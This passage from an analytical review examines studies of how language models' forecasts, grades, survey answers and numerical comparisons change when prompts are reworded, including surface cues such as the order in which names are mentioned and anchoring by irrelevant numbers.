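For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, the two square roots are 0.548 and 0.447. They add up to 0.995, so V is 0.010. The trader moves both prices to 0.55 and earns about one cent in a market with a subsidy of one dollar. Paleka and colleagues count a pair of forecasts as inconsistent if V is at least 0.01, so this pair barely counts as inconsistent.

| Forecast for one wording | Forecast for the other | Gap | V |
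|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.033 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

The same gap raises V more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. This suits forecasts because going from 2% to 10% makes an event five times as likely, while going from 50% to 60% makes it only 1.2 times as likely. Unlike the coefficient of variation, V is also the same whether the question is about the chance of rain or the chance of a dry day. V grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a few large gaps can dominate an average.

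### Forecasting models from 2024 and 2026

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the variants of each question, and a further model call rejected those that didn't fit. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on 56% of 200 pairs of rewordings from prediction markets, with an average V of 0.07, and on 53% of 300 pairs from news articles, with an average of 0.06. Two forecasts of 0.37 and 0.63 for the same event would give a V of 0.07. The typical gap was probably smaller than the 0.26 in that example, because large gaps raise the average disproportionately.

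These failures partly reflect sampling variability. The check compares single forecasts, and the paper notes that a forecaster's answers vary somewhat from run to run. It is therefore unclear how many of the failures o1-mini would have produced if it had received the same wording twice.

Passing the check is also weak evidence of skill. A model that answers 50% to everything has a V of zero on every pair. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), is 0.25, as bad as guessing. Among the forecasters in the paper, inconsistency between rewordings had a correlation of 0.57 with the Brier score on the market questions but only 0.13 on the news questions. The correlations were much stronger for a check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores worse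 than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B in its basic set-up, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy.

These models are now old. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of two newer ones, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, in a forecasting system called AuditForecast. The system searches the web, calculates a base probability, preferably from a quantitative model, and then multiplies the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence. Asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on a certain day, GPT-5.4 started from odds of 0.308. It multiplied them by 0.85 for weak stock futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to hold above $300, and by 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%.

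GPT-5.4-mini was no less steady than the larger GPT-5.4. Over five runs on each of 50 questions, their answers had average standard deviations of 0.039 and 0.041 respectively. The smaller model was less accurate on the paper's larger sets of questions from two prediction markets, with Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.127 against 0.123 on Polymarket and 0.107 against 0.087 on Kalshi. Much of the steadiness may come from the system, because on questions about stock prices GPT-5.4 used the same type of formula for the base probability 92% of the time, which leaves less room for chance than picking a probability directly.

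Cao and colleagues also test what they call naturally occurring paraphrases. These are the different descriptions that a model wrote for the same piece of evidence in different runs, such as "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" and "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry", rather than rewordings of the question. Another language model grouped the descriptions that meant the same thing. Within these groups, the evidence pointed in a consistent direction 86% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88% for GPT-5.4-mini. The size of the multiplier, on a logarithmic scale, had a standard deviation of 0.074 for GPT-5.4 and 0.030 for the smaller model, or about 8% and 3%. These results show that the models weigh the same evidence similarly from run to run, but whether they would give the same forecast if a user reworded the question remains untested.

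The five runs had a standard deviation of 0.04, so two runs of the same prompt will typically differ by about five percentage points by chance. A difference of that size passes the check easily when forecasts are around 50%, but forecasts of 3% and 8% fail it, with a V of 0.013. If the spread is as large for unlikely events, repeating the prompt could produce a failure without any rewording.

### Reworded instructions for rating text

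Companies and researchers often have one language model grade the output of another. The grade should depend on the text, not the wording of the instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five models on 12 datasets, using an original prompt and four rewordings for each kind of judgement. One version has the model judge whether a response is understandable, and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

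Their main measure is kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The table shows agreement across the five wordings, with the least and most consistent model for each judgement.

| Judgement | Scale | Lowest κ | Highest κ | Average κ |
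|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response interesting? | Yes or no | 0.15 (GPT-oss-120B) | 0.55 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.39 |
| Is it understandable? | Yes or no | 0.15 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.60 (GPT-oss-120B) | 0.31 |
| Is it correct? | 1–5 | 0.20 (Qwen3-VL-30B) | 0.85 (GPT-oss-120B) | 0.47 |
| Does the evidence support it? | 1–5 | 0.55 (GPT-4o) | 0.90 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.69 |
| How good is it overall? | 1–10 | 0.20 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.42 (Qwen3-VL-30B) | 0.28 |

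Agreement was highest where the rating could be based on something definite, such as a reference answer or a piece of evidence. No model was consistent on every judgement, and the same model could be the steadiest on one and the least steady on another. The study doesn't compare models of different sizes from the same family. Averaged over all judgements, κ was 0.44 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.34 for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL-30B, but these models come from different developers, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

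Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, because the models ran at a temperature close to zero. Five runs of an identical prompt gave a κ of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.40 across wordings. At a temperature of 0.7, however, repeating the same prompt gave a κ of only 0.39. A judge at that temperature can therefore be expected to disagree with itself about as much on an identical prompt as it does across wordings at a temperature near zero. The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.24 for rewording, which doesn't match its table. It may have pooled the results differently.

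Human raters who worked from the same set of wordings reached a κ of 0.80, but Subasic and colleagues normalised the human scores to a range from 0 to 1. If they did this by rescaling κ from its usual range of −1 to 1, the human figure corresponds to an ordinary κ of 0.60, and the models' disadvantage is smaller than it looks. The prompts were also not perfectly equivalent, since annotators rated the equivalence of the tasks at 76 out of 100 on average, and some rewordings changed the role given to the judge or the required form of the answer.

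Inconsistent grades don't always change which model ranks first. The researchers had a judge grade four models under each wording and compared the resulting rankings. For the overall quality of everyday dialogue, the ranking never changed, although single grades for overall quality had a κ of only 0.28. For correct answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test, positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between rankings, and one model ranged from first to last. Averaging over 100 responses probably cancels much of the inconsistency in single grades, so the ranking changes easily only when the models' average grades are close.

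### How coarse scales hide changes

A scale with few values can hide or exaggerate a change in the model's judgement. Suppose a model's estimate of an article's quality, on a scale of one to four stars, moves from 2.6 to 3.4 when the instructions change. If it must answer in whole stars, it gives 3 both times. A much smaller move, from 3.4 to 3.6, changes the answer from 3 to 4. Rounding forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points has the same effect. It hides a shift from 0.46 to 0.54, but turns a shift from 0.54 to 0.56 into one from 0.50 to 0.60, which fails the trader's check.

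Models favour a few values, which raises the agreement between wordings that would be expected by chance. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had Gemma 3 27B rate 2,780 British health and life science articles from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. In one typical run, it gave three stars to 2,643 articles (95%). If the model had assigned scores at random in these proportions under two different wordings, the two sets would still have agreed on about 90% of the articles.

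Whole-star ratings hide much of the variation in a model's scores. With prompts that offered only whole stars and didn't mention titles and abstracts, between 3% and 5% of scores changed when the researchers ran the same prompt again. With prompts that allowed fractions ("a value between"), 29% changed. Yet the fractional scores were slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.38 with a human expert's scores, compared with 0.35 for the closest whole-star prompts. Rounding to whole stars made the scores steadier by discarding information. This comparison concerns repeated runs, but rounding hides the effects of wording in the same way.

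Yes-or-no questions have the coarsest scale. Subasic and colleagues found that the wordings produced identical judgements more often on yes-or-no questions than on longer scales (32% against 14%), but agreement was lower once they corrected for chance (0.21 against 0.28). A judge that answers yes at random 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero.

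The same paper nevertheless recommends a single prompt for yes-or-no questions, because the original prompt gave the majority answer of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. This figure is weaker support than it seems, because the original prompt is one of the five wordings. Even if each answer were random, with a 90% chance of being yes, the original prompt would match the majority about 90% of the time.

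Words can also act as a coarse scale. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models a probability from 0 to 100, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked what number the phrase stands for. They point out that a model that uses only a few distinct values can't always return to the original number, even if it uses its phrases consistently. If it describes both 71 and 79 as "likely" and converts "likely" to 75, the eight-point difference is lost.

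A spread on a bounded scale therefore needs a second figure beside it, such as the correlation with human scores or the Brier score.

### Averaging over wordings

The article-rating study also tested whether combining several wordings works better than using one. It used 58 prompts that changed words such as "score" to "rate" or "grade", listed the possible scores, allowed fractions, or mentioned that the input was only a title and abstract. Most are close rewordings, but a few change the task, for example by asking for the lowest score the article might get. Five models rated every article once with each prompt. The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and the human expert's.

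| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Mean of single prompts | Average score over all 58 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Magistral | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

For all five models, averaging over the 58 prompts beat the best single prompt. It also removed the need to find that prompt, which would have been hard because the best wordings differ between models. Prompts that worked well for GPT-4.1 Mini tended to work badly for Gemma 3 (correlation −0.68). All the human scores come from one person, so the absolute values are uncertain, but every prompt was compared against the same scores.

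Averaging helps because the changes between answers carry information. An article that gets three stars under most wordings and four under a few is probably better than one that sometimes drops to two. If a model gave both articles three stars under every wording, averaging could not separate them. Comparing prompts by accuracy can hide this variation. DeepSeek R1's best and worst prompts were about equally accurate, but averaging nearly doubled the correlation, so its scores for individual articles must have changed a good deal from prompt to prompt.

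Part of the gain comes from having 58 answers instead of one, so running the same prompt 58 times might have achieved some of it. The results for Gemma 3 allow a fairer comparison because the researchers always averaged ten scores, either from one prompt or from a mixture of equivalent prompts. In 15 sets of prompts with complete data, mixing raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.05 over the average single prompt. In 11 of those sets, the researchers report that the mixture also beat the best single prompt. Varying the wording therefore helps more than repeating one prompt, but by much less than the table suggests.

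For GPT-4.1 Mini, the researchers also weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it. With a single prompt, this raised the average correlation from 0.40, for the score the model wrote, to 0.49, which is most of the improvement that 57 more prompts would have added. The method only works if the service provides the probabilities, and it is less reliable for fractional scores, which can take several tokens.

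Subasic and colleagues also found that averaging over wordings helped. On three datasets with human grades, the best single wording had correlations of 0.44 to 0.49 with those grades, while the average over five wordings had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55. Keeping a grade only if more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised the correlation further, to between 0.55 and 0.63. However, this drops the responses that the judge graded least consistently, which made up 41% of cases on scales with more than two values, so the further improvement partly reflects an easier set of responses.

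The evidence is less encouraging for forecasts. The price r at which the trader makes the guaranteed profit is a kind of average: its odds are the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds. Paleka and colleagues used this average to correct the forecasts of GPT-4o Mini. One round of correction isn't enough to make forecasts consistent. If a model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a rewording and 0.70 to a rewording of that rewording, the corrected forecasts for the question and its rewording are about 0.55 and 0.65, which are just as far apart as before. Forecasts can also agree and still be wrong, and repeating the procedure made them more consistent without reliably making them more accurate.

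### Survey answers

Opinion surveys use short scales too, and some researchers put survey questions to models to find out which culture's values the models' answers resemble. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey. They kept the questions fixed but wrote 30 versions of the instructions before them, combining ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen") with three tones. They also ran one version ten times with different random seeds, which separates the effect of the instructions from that of chance. The study doesn't test rewordings of the questions themselves.

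They add the two standard deviations and divide the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question (42%), meaning that the model's own variation was larger than the typical difference between models. Like the shares of variance for open estimates, the ratio depends partly on how far apart the averages are, so it can be high just because all the models give similar answers.

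Answers at the end of a scale hid instability here as well. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B answered 10 every time they gave a valid answer. Their estimates could shift considerably while the answer stayed at 10. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of 29 other framings than it did under the first. The standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 points, so the first answer was probably unusual, and the high count exaggerates how much the answers moved.

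The table compares three sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5. It shows the standard deviations, in points, for the three questions with scales from 1 to 10.

| Question | 1.5B, seeds | 1.5B, framing | 3B, seeds | 3B, framing | 7B, seeds | 7B, framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 2.36 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
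| Justifiability of abortion | 0.88 | 2.05 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average effect of framing falls from 1.12 points at 1.5B to 0.32 at 3B and 0.29 at 7B, so nearly all of the drop occurs between 1.5B and 3B. Framing changed the 1.5B model's answers on seven of the ten questions, the 3B model's on one and the 7B model's on six. The 3B model's apparent steadiness is partly due to the method, because the framing tests used greedy decoding while the seed tests used a temperature of 1. On the questions about God and abortion, its answers varied by about a point between seeds, but no framing changed its greedy answer. The framings may well have shifted its probabilities without changing which answer was most likely.

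OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. Under the same procedure, GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may reformulate its numbers in ways that their parser counts as different answers, but they have no direct evidence. Both models ran at their default temperatures, so their framing results partly reflect random variation.

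## Whether smaller models rely more on surface cues

A model asked which of two rivers is longer can recall both lengths and compare them, or it can pick the more famous river or the one mentioned first. Fame and order of mention are surface cues, which are features of a prompt or of the names in it that can influence an answer without bearing on what is true. If small models rely on such cues more than large ones do, that could help explain why their answers change more when a question is reworded, since rewording changes the question's surface features but not the facts.

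### Which river is longer?

In their main experiment, Lehmann and colleagues paired every entity with two others from the same set, one from the lower-valued half and one from the higher-valued half. They asked the ten models about each pair in 12 prompts, using three wordings to ask for the larger entity (for rivers, which one is longer, extends further or covers a longer distance) and three to ask for the smaller, each with the two names in both orders. The 118 chemical elements gave 118 × 2 × 12 = 2,832 comparisons per model.

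The researchers then compared each choice with the numbers the same model had given for the two entities. In every model, ranking the pairs by these numbers gave the right order substantially more often than the choices did. The smallest models' choices were barely more accurate than chance. Choices became more accurate as models grew, but the ranking by numbers did not always improve, so Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models do better because they make more use of their knowledge rather than because they have more of it.

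Part of the gap between numbers and choices comes from the scoring. For the numbers, the researchers used only the most confident of three answers, and the parser favored figures near the truth, which also helped. For the choices, they averaged over all 12 prompts. Suppose a model picks the right river in all six prompts where the order of the names helps and in one of the six where it hurts. It scores 58%, although a majority vote would give the right answer. If small models have a stronger bias from name order and less steady numbers, this scoring widens the gap most for them.

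### Three cues in a balanced subset

Lehmann and colleagues tested order of mention and two cues that belong to the names. They measured popularity by page views. For word association, they used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar company close together. For each quantity they picked five adjectives that suggest a high value (for rivers, "longest", "largest", "broadest", "deep" and "big") and five that suggest a low one, and averaged each group into a single vector, v⁺ and v⁻. The score of an entity with the vector e is

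cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻),

which is high when the name lies in the direction that leads from the "small" words to the "big" ones. The Red Fort in Delhi, 33 metres high, scores higher on this measure than the Colonius, a 266-metre tower in Cologne.

Popularity and association often favor the correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is using them or knowledge. The more popular river is the longer one in 61% of the pairs, and the more popular country has more inhabitants in 68%. But the more popular element has the higher atomic number in only 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

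To separate the cues, the researchers labeled every comparison with four yes-or-no features: whether the larger entity is the more popular one, whether it comes first, whether it has the higher association score, and whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly. For each wording, they counted the comparisons in the rarest of the 16 possible combinations and drew the same number at random from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each feature is present half the time, regardless of the other three.

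This balancing discards much of the data. For rivers, the subset keeps 7,728 of 18,302 comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B and 3,872 of 18,322 for Qwen3-32B. In half of each subset, the model's own numbers give the wrong answer. An accurate model has few such comparisons, so hard cases make up a far larger share of its subset than of the comparisons it ordinarily makes. The subsets also differ somewhat from model to model. Some sets are too small to balance. Covering all 16 combinations under each of the six wordings takes at least 96 comparisons, and six of the ten models kept fewer than that for chili peppers, so their subsets must be missing some combinations.

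### Risk ratios

For each feature F, the risk ratio compares accuracy with and without it:

RR = P(correct | F present) / P(correct | F absent).

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Order of mention was the strongest cue in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. If that model got half of the subset right, a ratio of 2 would mean 67% correct when the larger entity is in the position the model favors and 33% when it is in the other. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and word association about 1.05 to 1.15, and both effects persisted in the largest models. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest.

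The order effect is hard to dispute because every pair appears in both orders, so no hidden property of the rivers can produce it. Popularity and association are properties of the names, and either could be a proxy for something the researchers didn't measure, such as how often training texts give the river's length.

Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios between models. If p₀ is the accuracy without the feature and Δ is the gain from having it, then RR = 1 + Δ/p₀, so the same gain produces a smaller ratio in a more accurate model. The table shows two invented models with equal gains and includes the odds ratio, another common measure, which ranks them in the opposite order.

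| Model | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| More accurate | 70% | 90% | 20 | 1.29 | 3.86 |

Despite their own warning, the researchers conclude from the ratios that cues influence smaller models more and that larger models rely more on their knowledge. A larger model's lower order ratio is weak evidence for this, because higher accuracy alone would lower the ratio.

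Comparing two features within one model gives better support. In a balanced subset, accuracy with and without a feature always averages out to the model's overall accuracy, so the feature with the higher ratio also has the larger gap in points. Order had a higher ratio than the model's own numbers in most small and medium models, but in the largest models the ratio for the numbers was about equal or higher. The objection about baselines doesn't apply to this shift, but the calculation slightly favors order. Models differ in which position they prefer, so the paper reports either the order ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, and chance can only push that figure up. With eight comparisons in each position, a model with no preference might get five right in one and four in the other, a ratio of 1.25. Errors in the extracted numbers also pull the ratio for the model's own numbers towards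 1, and small models probably have more of these errors.

### Predicting choices from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues also tested how well the cues alone predict a model's choices, right or wrong. For each model, wording and quantity, they fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting one of two outcomes. Its inputs are whether the first entity is more popular and whether it has the higher association score, and its constant term captures any general preference for a position. They then tested each regression on comparisons they had held back. The table gives the average share of choices predicted correctly.

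| Family | Smallest model | Medium model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 59% (1B) | 66% (8B) | – |
| OLMo 2 | 60% (1B) | 70% (7B) | 65% (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 69% (1.7B) | 66% (8B) | 65% (32B) |
| Mistral | – | 67% (7B) | 64% (24B) |

For the smallest models, the regression predicted choices better than the rule that a model always makes choices consistent with its own numerical answers. For larger models, the rule did better, though the regression remained competitive. According to the paper, this is evidence that cues largely override knowledge in small models.

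The percentages in the table don't fit that reading well. The two 1B models' choices are the least predictable of all and follow neither cues nor numbers closely, so the regression beats the number rule there mostly because the rule does so badly. Cues predict the largest model's choices less well than the smallest's only in the Qwen3 and Mistral families, by four and three points respectively.

The accuracies of 64 and 65% also do not show that the largest models use cues much. Popularity and association are correlated with the truth, so they would partly predict the choices of even a model that ignored both and always answered correctly. The better of the two cues in each set (for elements, a bet on the less popular one) would predict such a model's choices correctly 62% of the time on average.

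The comparison also favored the regression, because it is fitted to each model's answers and the number rule is not. If a model picks the first name 65% of the time regardless of the entities, the regression learns that pattern and predicts 65% of the answers correctly, while the number rule predicts 50%. A fairer test would fit the numbers and the position together, then check how much popularity and association improve the predictions.

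Combining the two predictions sorts every choice into one of four cases.

| Choice agrees with the model's own numbers | Choice agrees with the cue prediction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Numbers |
| Yes | Yes | Numbers or cues |
| No | Yes | Cues |
| No | No | Unexplained |

Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B had more cue cases than number cases, while the larger models had more number cases. This difference restates the earlier result, because the share of cue cases minus the share of number cases always equals the regression's accuracy minus the number rule's. The new finding is that choices were mostly correct in number cases and mostly wrong in cue cases. This helps to explain why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B rank entities well by their numbers but choose badly. They often followed a cue that contradicted a correct pair of numbers.

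For choices that agreed with both predictions, the researchers swapped the two names and asked again. If a model keeps its answer when the cue prediction reverses, order didn't decide the answer. Small and medium models such as Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switched to the other entity, as the regression predicted. In larger models such as Mistral-24B and OLMo2-32B, about half of the choices still agreed with both predictions after the swap, and about 30% agreed only with the numerical prediction. This test is the most direct evidence that order matters more in smaller models, because it changes only the order. But the 30% share was similar in almost all the models, so even in small models there are some comparisons where order doesn't decide the answer, perhaps those where the two numbers are very far apart.

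### Cues and unsteady numbers

The experiment ties surface cues to wording sensitivity through the coefficient of variation (CV) of each entity's three numerical answers. Lehmann and colleagues compared number cases with cue cases on several measures, using Cohen's d:

d = (mean in number cases − mean in cue cases) / typical standard deviation within a case.

Cue cases had higher coefficients of variation and larger numerical errors, most clearly in the largest models. A model was more likely to choose in line with a cue when the length it gave for a river changed with the wording. Cue cases also had smaller gaps between the model's two numbers, and the effect size for this difference (Cohen's d) rose from about 0.04 at 1B parameters to 0.79 at 32B. If the gaps follow bell curves of equal width, 79% of number cases at 32B have a larger gap than the average cue case, compared with 52% at 1B.

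The researchers infer that larger models choose their strategy more sensibly, relying on numbers when they are trustworthy and on cues otherwise. They add that the analysis is descriptive and doesn't identify causes.

Noise in the extracted numbers could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model gives one river's length as 300 kilometres under one wording and 500 under another, and a second river's length as 400 under every wording. If the extracted length of the first river is 500 but the model uses a value closer to 300 when it compares the two, it will name the second river as longer. Its choice then contradicts the extracted numbers, even though it did compare lengths. Such conflicts happen mainly where answers vary with the wording and the two values are close, which is also where the paper finds the cases it attributes to surface cues.

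The link between unsteady numbers and cues is probably real in the large models. If noise were the whole explanation, the regression would match the conflicting choices only about as often as it matches choices in general, leaving roughly one unexplained case for every two cue cases. The paper reports that unexplained cases are rare in large models. The low accuracy of cue cases also supports the link, because a cue that conflicts with good numbers should mislead. The strength of the link is less certain. The analysis uses the logarithm of the CV, which is undefined when the CV is zero, so the result depends on the value substituted for zero. This affects large models most, since they more often give the same number three times.

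### Reversed and reworded comparisons

A model that knows which of two rivers is longer should also know which is shorter. Lehmann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to drop when the question asked for the smaller entity. This drop was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were also more likely to give the same answer to all three wordings of a question.

A model that relies on popularity would show such a gap. If it always names the more popular river, it gets 61% of the "longer" questions right but only 39% of the "shorter" ones, because it gives the same answer to both. A model that always names the first river scores 50% on both kinds of question, so it shows no gap. It also gives the same answer under all three wordings as long as the order stays fixed, so it looks perfectly steady. The accuracy gap and the consistency across wordings can therefore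 both miss the effect of order, the strongest cue in the experiment. Counting how often a model names the same river as both the longer and the shorter of a pair would detect it.

The rewordings were mild. For buildings and cities, all three versions contain the same question and differ only in the instruction before it, such as "Only state the name" or "Provide only the name". Agreement would probably be lower with the wordings that different users would choose.

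### Reasoning before the choice

When Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before choosing, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, while the effect of order weakened but remained decisive in the 1.7B model. The case shares suggest a larger gain in agreement of about 11 points, from a 6-point rise in number cases and a 5-point rise in cases where numbers and cues coincide. The two figures for the gain in agreement should be equal, so at least one is approximate or comes from a different selection of comparisons.

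Even with reasoning, in many of the traces that the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it, rather than simply compare the two numbers. Asked whether the Breg or the Krka is shorter, Qwen3-32B correctly chose the Breg, but its reasoning included the Krka's fame as a tourist attraction and the idea that longer rivers can have more features such as waterfalls.

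Longer reasoning can make models rely more on irrelevant features. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had models predict grades from data that included spurious features. Without worked examples, all the Claude models tested made worse predictions as they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's o4-mini stayed stable. Worked examples removed the problem for the Claude models but not for o3-mini.

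### Patterns planted in the prompt

Earlier research found that larger models exploit cues more. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one particular label, then put the same trigger into test texts with a different label. A model that had learned to associate the trigger with the first label would get these wrong.

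GPT-2, a model family from 2019, had the largest losses. With the trigger word, its large version lost 33.7 points of accuracy on average and its base version only 1.0. But the base version was close to chance to begin with, at 50 to 52% accuracy on these two-way tasks, so it had learned almost nothing from the examples. The OPT family had learned the tasks at every size. Its losses in points, averaged over four datasets, were as follows.

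| OPT model | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The trend depends almost entirely on the 13B model, and even that model lost less than the 1.3B one in two of the eight comparisons. Still, Tang and colleagues identified a kind of cue that larger models may well rely on more than smaller ones. The trigger is a real pattern in the examples, and a model that learns better from examples will also learn that pattern better. The order in which a question mentions two rivers carries no such information, so a model can ignore it just by relying on what it knows.

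These models are much less capable than current ones, and the task was classification, not estimation. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested newer models on six kinds of shortcut, including word overlap, negation and writing style. It found that they still relied on shortcuts frequently, even with worked examples in the prompt. It also found that step-by-step reasoning might help.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also set a pattern that shifts a model's later judgements. *AMEL* (2026) measured this shift in standard deviations. Among Anthropic's models, the shift towards the earlier messages fell slightly with size, from 0.22 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6. Among Google's, it rose from 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.27 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the samples were small. Qwen3 4B's judgements shifted away from the earlier messages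 by 0.19. Two families are too few to settle how size affects the shift, but their opposite trends make a general rule less likely.

### Anchoring by irrelevant numbers

For numerical answers, the most relevant cue is another number in the prompt. Anchoring, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1970s, is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that came up earlier. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models for it. In 60 questions, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given value, and then estimated it. Another 40 questions came after an irrelevant statement. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican followed a statement about a slot machine that stopped on 114.

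For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers used the anchor index:

anchor index = | (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |.

An index of 0.5 means the estimates moved half as far as the anchors did, and people usually score 0.4 to 0.6. For the irrelevant numbers, the measure was the average relative difference between answers with and without the anchor. A question counted as anchored if this difference exceeded 0.2 and was statistically significant.

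| Model | Anchor index | Relative difference after an irrelevant number | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.23 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.16 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.11 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 5% |

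Every measure falls from the smaller to the larger model within each family, but the relative difference exaggerates the fall. The researchers drew 100 random answers with the anchor and 100 without, and compared them in pairs, so random variation counts as a difference. A model that answers 4, 5 or 6 kilograms with equal probability would have a relative difference of 0.18 even if the anchor had no effect. Small models' answers tend to vary more from run to run, which raises their scores. The anchor index uses medians, so random variation affects it much less. It falls only from 0.50 to 0.46 between the two Qwen2.5 models, but clearly in the other two families. However, the 1B Llama and the 0.5B Qwen gave unusable answers to at least a tenth of these questions.

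The reasoning model in the table is also by far the largest model of known size, so its low scores may be due to its reasoning or its size. When Huang and colleagues had the smaller models set themselves a standard and think again before answering, anchoring by the higher-or-lower questions fell, from 38% to 19% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. But anchoring by irrelevant numbers rose, from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5 7B.

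In a much larger comparison, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025, *The Bias is in the Details*) gave 45 models multiple-choice questions with anchors and calculated the share of responses that did not follow the anchor. This share generally rose with model size in Qwen2.5 but showed no size trend in Llama 3 or Gemma 3. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.56 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, 0.58 at 7B, 0.70 at 14B, 0.72 at 32B and 0.76 at 72B. For Llama 3, it was 0.64 at 1B, 0.54 at 3B and 8B, and about 0.66 at 70B. For Gemma 3, it was 0.65 at 1B, 0.56 at 4B and 0.61 at 12B.

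The 1B models' good results are probably an artefact of the scoring. Knipper and colleagues count any response that doesn't follow the anchor as resistance, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. If one option in three reflects the anchor, a model that guesses at random scores 0.67, as high as the 70B Llama models score. From 3B or 4B upwards, where random answers should affect the scores less, resistance mostly rises with size in all three families.

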